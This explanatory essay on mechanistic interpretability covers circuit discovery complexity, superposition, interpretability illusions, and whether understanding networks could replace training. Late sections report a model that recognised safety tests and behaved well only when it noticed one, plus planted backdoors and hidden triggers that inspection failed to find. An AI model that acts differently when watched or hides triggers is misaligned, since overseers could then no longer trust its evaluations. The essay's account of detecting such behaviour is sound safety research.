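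Suppose we add two more hidden neurons, *only-x* and *only-y*, to the hand-made threshold network for exclusive-or. The output neuron still switches on when the weighted total is at least 1:

| Neuron | Switches on when | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| *either* | at least one input is on | +1 |
| *both* | both inputs are on | −1 |
| *only-x* | x is on and y is off | +1 |
| *only-y* | y is on and x is off | +1 |

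This network also computes exclusive-or. Setting different subsets of its four neurons to zero gives 16 possible circuits, six of which still give the right answer on all four inputs. The two smallest are *either* with *both*, and *only-x* with *only-y*. They share no neurons and use different methods.

One circuit can also have several interpretations. In the first circuit, the output neuron could compute "*either* and not *both*" or the exclusive-or of *either* and *both*. These descriptions differ only when *both* is on and *either* is off, which no input can cause.

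In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched for every explanation of tiny networks trained on logic functions. They tried two common strategies. One finds a circuit and then interprets it, and the other starts with a possible algorithm and looks for where the network carries it out. Both strategies produced many explanations that fitted the same behaviour. The networks were small enough to check every candidate, so an incomplete search can't explain the result.

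Having several valid explanations may do no harm if each one lets people predict and control the network. A designer who wants a network for exclusive-or can use either of the two small circuits. But the circuits make different predictions about what happens to the four-neuron network when someone removes a neuron:

| Neuron removed | Prediction from *either* and *both* | Prediction from *only-x* and *only-y* | What happens |
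|---|---|---|---|
| *either* | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| *both* | Fails | Still works | Fails |
| *only-x* | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| *only-y* | Still works | Fails | Still works |

Each circuit predicts the answer to every input, but only an account of all four neurons correctly predicts the effect of every removal. The backup name movers in GPT-2 caused the same kind of problem, because they took over when Wang and colleagues removed the main name movers.

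Networks can have different weights and still produce the same outputs. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it doesn't change them, and neither does renumbering the neurons. Likewise, two explanations of a network are equally useful for predicting and controlling it if they agree about every input and every intervention. But nobody can test every input and intervention in a large network, so researchers may not know whether two explanations agree.

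### The cost of finding a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable. One version is to decide whether a multilayer perceptron contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a single given input.

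This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but nobody knows a method that finds a circuit quickly in every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Trying every subset of 50 neurons would take about 10¹⁵ runs.

A circuit that works on one input may fail on another. In the four-neuron network, *either* alone gives the right answer when only one input is on, but the wrong answer when both are on. The global version of the problem therefore requires a circuit that matches the network on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit can then be impractical, since 50 yes-or-no inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations. This version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues use the difference between local and global tests to explain how a circuit can look convincing but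 be misleading.

Less ambitious searches can be fast. For a single input, a researcher can remove neurons one at a time, keeping each removal that doesn't change the output, until removing any remaining neuron would change it. For a network with 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about 500,000 runs. But the result may not be the smallest circuit. Suppose three neurons contribute 1, 1 and 2 to an output that switches on at 2. Removing the third neuron first leaves two neurons that are both necessary, even though the third alone would have been enough. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that computers can efficiently solve some more modest but still useful versions of circuit discovery.

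NP-completeness describes the worst case. Researchers prove it by showing that some networks encode problems already known to be hard, but a network trained on photographs may contain nothing similar. For example, the repeated pattern in InceptionV1's curve detectors made them fairly easy to explain. Assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, the proofs rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on every network, but there could still be one for the networks people actually train.

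They also don't show that such a method exists. ARC has not fully explained a trained network with only 432 parameters, although that could reflect current methods more than a mathematical limit. The limits are firmer for networks that someone has deliberately tampered with because, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find certain planted behaviours.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

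Superposition is a second source of difficulty. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them with ReLU neurons. The features differed in importance, and the researchers varied how often each one was active.

When the five features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

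A simplified version with five equally important features shows what this arrangement costs. Let A to E be arrows of length 1, with each arrow 72° from the next. The network adds the arrows for the active features and reads each feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow. Two neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and any other pair has one of cos 144° = −0.81. This gives the following readings:

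| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The unwanted readings are called interference. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes it in the first two rows, leaving only the active features. In the third row, however, the ReLU leaves only B, which isn't active. The arrows for A and C add up to an arrow in exactly the direction of B, with length 0.62. If features can have any strength, it is impossible to tell from these two numbers whether the network is storing A and C or a weak B.

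This kind of error is rare when the features are rarely active. If each feature is independently active 10% of the time, there is about a 3.6% chance that exactly two are active and they aren't neighbours. If each is active 1% of the time, the chance is about 0.05%. The network stores more features but makes occasional mistakes as a result.

More dimensions make the trade-off much more favourable, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically only about 0.03 in size. Ten active features would then together add interference of about 0.1 to the reading of another.

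Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks may be noisily simulating much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, recovering the mechanism would require reconstructing the larger network from the smaller one. They are cautious about generalizing their results because their networks were tiny and learned from artificial data.

### Computing with overlapping features

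A network also has to combine its features. Hänni and colleagues studied a simple case in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The network receives *m* yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and must compute "and" for every pair. With 1,000 inputs, using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

A layer can do this with far fewer neurons by reusing them. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to a random tenth of the inputs with weights of 1. Each has a bias of −1, so it computes ReLU(number of connected inputs that are on − 1). About 100 neurons are connected to both input *i* and input *j*. To find out whether both are on, we can average the activations of those 100 neurons:

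- If *i* and *j* are the only inputs on, every one of the 100 neurons gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1.
- If *i* and some other input *k* are on, only the neurons that are also connected to *k* give 1. This is about a tenth of them, so the average is about 0.1.
- If only *i* is on, every neuron gives 0.

A threshold of 0.5 separates the right answer from the interference. A person can write these weights with a random number generator and one rule, but each neuron helps compute the answers for thousands of pairs, so it would be hard to tell what a neuron is for from its weights alone.

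Training may produce a different solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies the same problem in a toy model and describes dense circuits, whereas each neuron in the layer described above uses only a tenth of the inputs. Knowing one way to compute in superposition therefore doesn't show how a particular trained network does it.

The layer above has a separate input and output for every feature, but in a deep network each layer's inputs and outputs would be in superposition too. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of neurons needed in this harder case. To compute a chosen list of *M* pairwise "ands", its construction needs on the order of √M · log M neurons, and no network can use fewer than about √(M log M) if each weight has a fixed number of bits. The construction makes no errors, and designers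 can stack several copies to compute in sequence. Hänni and colleagues' method for inputs in superposition needs about M^(2/3) neurons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million outputs would take about 10,000 neurons with their method and 1,000 with Adler and Shavit's.

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of 1,000 "ands" over 1,000 inputs, with only the weights changing between lists. Each "and" could take any of 499,500 pairs of inputs, and choosing one pair takes about 18.9 bits. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold about 18,900 bits in total. At 8 bits per weight, this is about 2,400 weights, or a square layer of about 49 neurons. A slightly more involved argument covers networks that sometimes make mistakes.

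The bounds also show that, for problems like this one, a layer of *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, even though the number it can store in almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Since a square layer has n² weights, the number of features a network computes can't grow much faster than its number of weights.

If a network has to compute a million unrelated "ands" over a million inputs, its weights need about 39 million bits, however they are designed, and the designer has to know which two inputs each "and" combines. The same limit applies to shrinking a trained network by removing weights, storing them less precisely or training a smaller copy.

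The limit is much lower when the list follows a rule. "Every pair of neighbouring inputs" takes only a few words to specify, however many inputs there are, and a short program can write the weights. The counting argument therefore shows only that networks able to compute arbitrary lists need long descriptions, not that every large network does.

Adler and Shavit's construction is also encouraging for people who want to understand trained networks. When no input affects too many outputs, it sends each input along overlapping "computational channels" that belong to particular outputs. Adler and colleagues later found this technique in toy networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The design therefore gave researchers something to look for in trained weights, as discrete logarithms did for modular multiplication.

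### Convincing results without the right mechanism

Even when a network has a clear mechanism, a test may lead researchers to the wrong part of it. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one such illusion, which can occur when researchers swap activations along a single direction.

Suppose a network decides whether a text is French or English. One of its activations is 1 for French and −1 for English, but later layers ignore it. A second activation would make the network answer "French" if it rose to 1, but it is 0 on every normal text. The network makes its decision elsewhere. The two activations are (1, 0) for a French text and (−1, 0) for an English one.

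A researcher now replaces the part of the English text's activations along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the same part from the French text. This gives (0, 1), and because the second activation has risen to 1, the network's answer changes to "French". The diagonal seems to carry the information that the network uses, but the first activation has no effect on the answer and the second normally never changes. Swapping each activation separately would reveal the mistake, because neither swap changes the answer.

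Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some intuitive and useful explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the examples in real networks to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their method. The disagreement is about how often the problem occurs in practice. The arithmetic in the small example holds either way, so a change in the output isn't enough to show that a direction is part of the network's normal mechanism.

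Sparse autoencoders can give misleading results in a different way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies of those models with random weights, which can't do anything useful with language.

To score a feature, another language model first wrote an explanation of it from texts that activate it strongly. The model then saw texts with some words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control experiment that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers as its embedding.

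The control suggests that random models score so well because they still give each word the same embedding every time, and later layers turn it into activations that remain partly consistent. A sparse autoencoder can then find a direction for one word. In one of the random models, a feature's strongest activations were all on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model gave the feature a more abstract-sounding explanation, nouns for people or organisations with authority over something.

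Heap and colleagues also showed in small experiments that random networks can preserve superposition in their inputs and may strengthen it. They did not determine which of these effects explains the results for language models.

There are good arguments against dismissing sparse autoencoders altogether. When Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each feature, they found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. This difference did not show up in the average score. Some features in the trained models responded to many words and still had accurate explanations, as we would expect of abstract concepts.

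The result also depends on the model and the data. The scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models were relatively low. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores clearly separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has learned something from training.

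Tests on behaviour avoid much of this problem. A random model predicts text very badly whether or not researchers replace its activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, so it has no ability that a feature could explain. In a trained model, researchers can change a feature and check whether the output changes as predicted, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count in Claude. A readable label is only the starting point for such a test, because features found in a random network can have readable labels too.

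## Whether full understanding would let us replace training

If researchers overcame these obstacles and could explain everything a trained network does, perhaps they could discard the network and write its replacement directly. Some people hope for this. Others doubt that a usable explanation exists, or want one for reasons unrelated to replacing training.

### Extracting the algorithm and discarding the network

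Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go furthest in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful AI systems to consist of code with a mathematical proof that it meets a human specification. Under their plan, AI first discovers the algorithms and knowledge a task requires, for example by training a neural network. It then turns them into ordinary code and proves that the code meets the specification. People run this code instead of the network.

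Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are special only in how they learn. Gradient descent can improve a network a little at a time because the loss has a slope for every weight. Programs have no such slopes, so finding a good one means searching through separate candidates, and with 50 possible symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ programs that are 100 symbols long. Once training has found a good method, they say, the slopes no longer matter, and conventional software can run the method just as efficiently.

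Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways of getting the code. A language model could write down its own knowledge, as physicists write down laws of motion. They worry that this might require human-level general intelligence, by which point it could be too late for safety. Alternatively, a separate AI system could extract the algorithm from the network's weights, as MIPS already does for some small recurrent networks.

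If either route worked, written weights would mostly be unnecessary, because anyone who has an algorithm as code can run the code. Compiling it into weights is extra work and usually makes it slower. The experiments by Goworek and colleagues and by Lehmann support this, since language models were better at writing programs than at writing networks. Written weights are still useful when a calculation has to happen inside a language model, as in Sah's arithmetic circuits, or when someone wants to train the design further.

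The extracted code only has to do the task and meet the specification, not match the network in every detail, so the plan is easier than fully explaining the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect the code to perform as well as the network. That is plausible for an algorithm but less so for stored facts. A program that names capital cities needs a table of capitals, with as many entries in code as in weights. A proof could show that the program reads the right row, but not that the capital listed there is correct.

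Another difficulty is writing the specification. Nobody can state formally what a cat looks like, so nobody can prove that a program recognises cats. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also point out that people could require an opaque AI system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. That might be enough for some purposes, and nobody would need to understand the system's weights.

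### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording think the best short account of a trained network is the recipe people already have for making it, which consists of the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. Papers about famous networks give short equations for each part of this recipe and then point to the data, which is too large to read aloud. People can adapt the recipe to new tasks, but can do little with the finished weights alone beyond the original task.

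Some neuroscientists hope for a description in between, like the one physicists have for gases. A gas has too many atoms to describe one at a time, but its temperature and pressure predict much of its behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for gases because the atoms are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique. Trained weights aren't interchangeable either, since shuffling them destroys what the network has learned.

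The recipe leaves out a lot that people want to know. Networks trained on modular addition with the same recipe but different random starts used different frequencies, and we can't tell from the recipe which ones a network will use. We also can't tell from it whether a particular language model has a hidden trigger. Lillicrap and Kording's account explains how to get a network that works, but we would still have to study the network to find out how it works.

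In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what an advanced model does, we could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem ages ago. They also warn that a summary leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

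An explanation doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, however, because people can read only the part they need, as programmers do with software that has millions of lines of code. A commenter on the forum post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* also objects to this, arguing that being certain about one part of a network requires checking that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer, which takes all the detail. GPT-2's backup name movers are an example of such hidden structure. The objection convincingly shows that reading one part can't give certainty, but doing so can still give useful approximate answers.

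Hinton's argument also has a gap, because simple rules can exist for a long time before anyone finds them. Networks for modular multiplication seemed to have no simple pattern until Nguyen reordered the numbers. Even when a task has a simple method, a network trained on it can take much longer to describe than that method. Llama3-8B seems to do arithmetic with a large collection of approximate rules, although children learn a short method that always works.

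In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with an animal. This makes explanations easier to find, but no shorter. Biologists also understand a great deal about animals but can't assemble one from parts.

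Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is often cited against building knowledge into AI systems by hand. Looking back over 70 years of research on problems such as chess, Go, speech and vision, he found that methods relying on human knowledge helped at first, but general methods that used more computation to search and learn eventually overtook them. This is good evidence about which research strategies succeed, but weaker evidence about whether people could write down a network's knowledge after training has found it.

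### Rules and stored knowledge

Whether full understanding would let us replace training depends a great deal on what the network has learned. A rule covers cases that nobody has listed. Gromov's formula for modular addition works for 97 numbers, and it would be the same length for a million numbers, which form a trillion pairs. But knowing one fact, such as the capital of France, doesn't help anyone work out another, such as the capital of Mongolia, so a network that knows 200 capitals must be given all 200.

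Much knowledge falls between these two. Adding "-ed" gives the past tense of most English verbs, but a designer would also have to list "went", "bought" and the other exceptions. Many patterns in language hold only some of the time, and a good model has to represent how often each one holds.

Testing a network on cases withheld from training helps to distinguish a rule from a list of separate facts. The modular addition network could add pairs of numbers left out of its training, but a network can't learn one country's capital from the capitals of other countries.

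A designer who knows the mechanism can get the missing information from data, and sometimes this doesn't require gradient descent. Take a network with one weight, output = w·x, and two examples: an input of 1 should give 2, and an input of 2 should give 5. The weight with the smallest total squared error is

w = (1·2 + 2·5) / (1² + 2²) = 12/5 = 2.4.

This takes one calculation, with no random starting weight or repeated steps, but the 2.4 still depends entirely on the examples. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* describes a larger version, in which a language model replaces the optimiser but still needs the data. It reads a complete dataset and then writes every weight of a network without running any code.

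A very simple language model can work the same way. For each token, the designer counts how often every possible token comes next in a large collection of text, converts the counts to shares, and uses the logarithms of the shares as logits. If "New" appears 1,000 times and "York" comes next 300 times, the logit for "York" after "New" is ln 0.3, or about −1.2. Every number in this model has a clear meaning. But with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, and the designer can't fill them in without the text. The model would also write badly, because it predicts each token from only the one before it.

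The missing information can also come from a model that has already learned it. Chawla and Dhiman copied the weights of a trained story model. Astra wrote networks using knowledge from its own training. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* mentions an earlier example, the fast weight programmers of 1992, in which one network, trained by gradient descent, produces the weights of another.

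*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks that are hard to write clean rules for, such as picking out important lines in a computer's log or repairing malformed data files. Its system compiles a plain-language description into a small neural program that runs on the user's own machine. A short description can't cover every case of what makes a log line important, so much of that judgement has to come from the compiler.

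People who write weights by hand also rely on information from the world, such as what they have learned about balloons and capital cities. Fully understanding a network could save them from searching for a method, but it couldn't give them the information the method needs unless "understanding" includes knowing everything stored in the weights.

### How much a designer would have to write

We can roughly estimate the work of specifying a small language model by hand. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know about 30,000 categories of objects and store more than a megabyte of information about their language. A megabyte is 8 million yes-or-no choices. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more such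 concepts.

The times in this table are guesses, and a working year is 2,000 hours:

| What the designer writes | Number of items | Time per item | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that describe a language | 8 million | 10 seconds | 11 |
| 100 facts about each category of object | 3 million | 1 minute | 25 |
| Descriptions of the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet | 30 million | 1 minute | 250 |
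| Descriptions of a billion concepts | 1 billion | 1 minute | 8,300 |
| Every weight in GPT-2 small | 124 million | 10 minutes | 10,300 |

A hundred people could write the facts about objects in only three months, and language models could write them much faster. Ok and Lee's network could answer half of its science questions with a table of 4,288 facts, about 700 times smaller than that list. But a language model also has to estimate how likely each word is in each context, which a list of facts doesn't cover.

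The last two rows are harder to interpret. Amodei probably has larger models than GPT-2 in mind, since 124 million weights couldn't compute a billion unrelated features. A skilled designer might also need far fewer weights than a trained network uses, as in the contest to build small adders. But describing a concept doesn't specify its connections. If each of a billion concepts had ten connections, and each connection took another minute, the total would rise to about 92,000 working years.

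The main obstacle to designing weights by hand is probably knowing what numbers to write, rather than the labour, because AI systems can do a lot of that. A person can easily say that "kettle" makes "boiled" more likely, but can't tell by reflection whether it should raise the logit by 2.1 or 2.4. The designer could find out by counting words in a large collection of text, but that would be learning from data again.

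### Why people want to understand networks they keep

Most of the case for interpretability doesn't depend on replacing training. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" that could check a model for many kinds of problems, including a tendency to deceive. Developers would use it alongside training, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. In 2025, he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability getting this far within 5 to 10 years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

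Amodei's evidence includes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. Amodei concedes that researchers had found only a small number of circuits and that a model probably contains millions. If a model has a billion concepts, 30 million features would be about 3% of them.

A scan only has to recognise signs of a problem, so it could still work without finding the rest. But when Astra inspected poisoned models in November 2026, it never found the trigger. Full understanding is further away. ARC argues that understanding networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a model with billions.

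Amodei credits Chris Olah with saying that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. People choose the conditions for growth, as a gardener chooses a trellis, but not the exact shape that results. Olah and Amodei see this as a reason to study what is inside these systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare describes the fact that AI systems are "grown, not crafted" as one of the core sources of danger in their argument. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* adds that AI systems violate many assumptions people make about handcrafted software.

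Developers today train language models rather than choosing their weights by hand. Nobody at Alibaba chose the weights that made Qwen repeat itself. But a trained network isn't necessarily beyond understanding, as the work on modular addition shows. Designing a network by hand also doesn't guarantee that its makers understand it. Jane Street, for example, hadn't known about the mistake in its hand-written puzzle network.

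Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for complete explanations. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, says that progress towards that goal was disappointing and lists obstacles including superposition across layers, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and networks that compensate when researchers remove a part. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it works. Wiblin's summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda says that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda recommends a portfolio of different methods that each add some confidence.

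The team's main example is Anthropic's usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better.

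This is a good example of useful partial understanding, because the researchers got a more realistic test result without knowing how the model recognises tests. It is weaker evidence about what caused the change. The Google DeepMind team warns that researchers have to rule out side effects of such an intervention, and it doesn't claim that attempts at full understanding are useless or should stop.

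*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies to this change of direction. It gives the personal view of a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, who compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see directly what a program is doing. People who fix a model without knowing why the fix works won't know when it might fail. The writer admits that full understanding might be impossible, and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

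The writer's next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. One way is to train models whose weights are mostly zero, as Gao and colleagues did. So even this more ambitious plan could rely on gradient descent to find the weights, while people try to make the result readable.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Discussions of this subject often move between three claims. One is that people or programs can write the weights for a task. Another is that researchers can explain a particular trained network. The last is that people can do the task without training anything. The evidence for each differs from task to task:

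| Task | Written weights | Explanation of trained networks | Doing without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding modulo a fixed number | Yes | Detailed, for many networks | Yes |
| Finding the second-largest of ten numbers | Yes, 99% accurate | Incomplete | Yes |
| Naming capital cities | Yes, from a list | Partial | Yes, from a list |
| Recognising handwritten digits | About 50% accurate, or 82% with average images | Incomplete | Only with lower accuracy so far |
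| Continuing ordinary text | Only very crude models | A few small mechanisms | No |

The second row shows that writing a network is different from explaining one, since ARC wrote an accurate network but couldn't explain the trained one.

An explanation of how a network works may also not be enough to replace training, because even if we know how the network looks up facts, we would still have to put the facts into it. The easiest way for a company to get a chatbot would usually be to copy the trained network's weights or train a new network on the text.

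Replacing training doesn't require anyone to write weights. The final product of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan is ordinary code, and a pocket calculator adds ten-digit numbers without a neural network.
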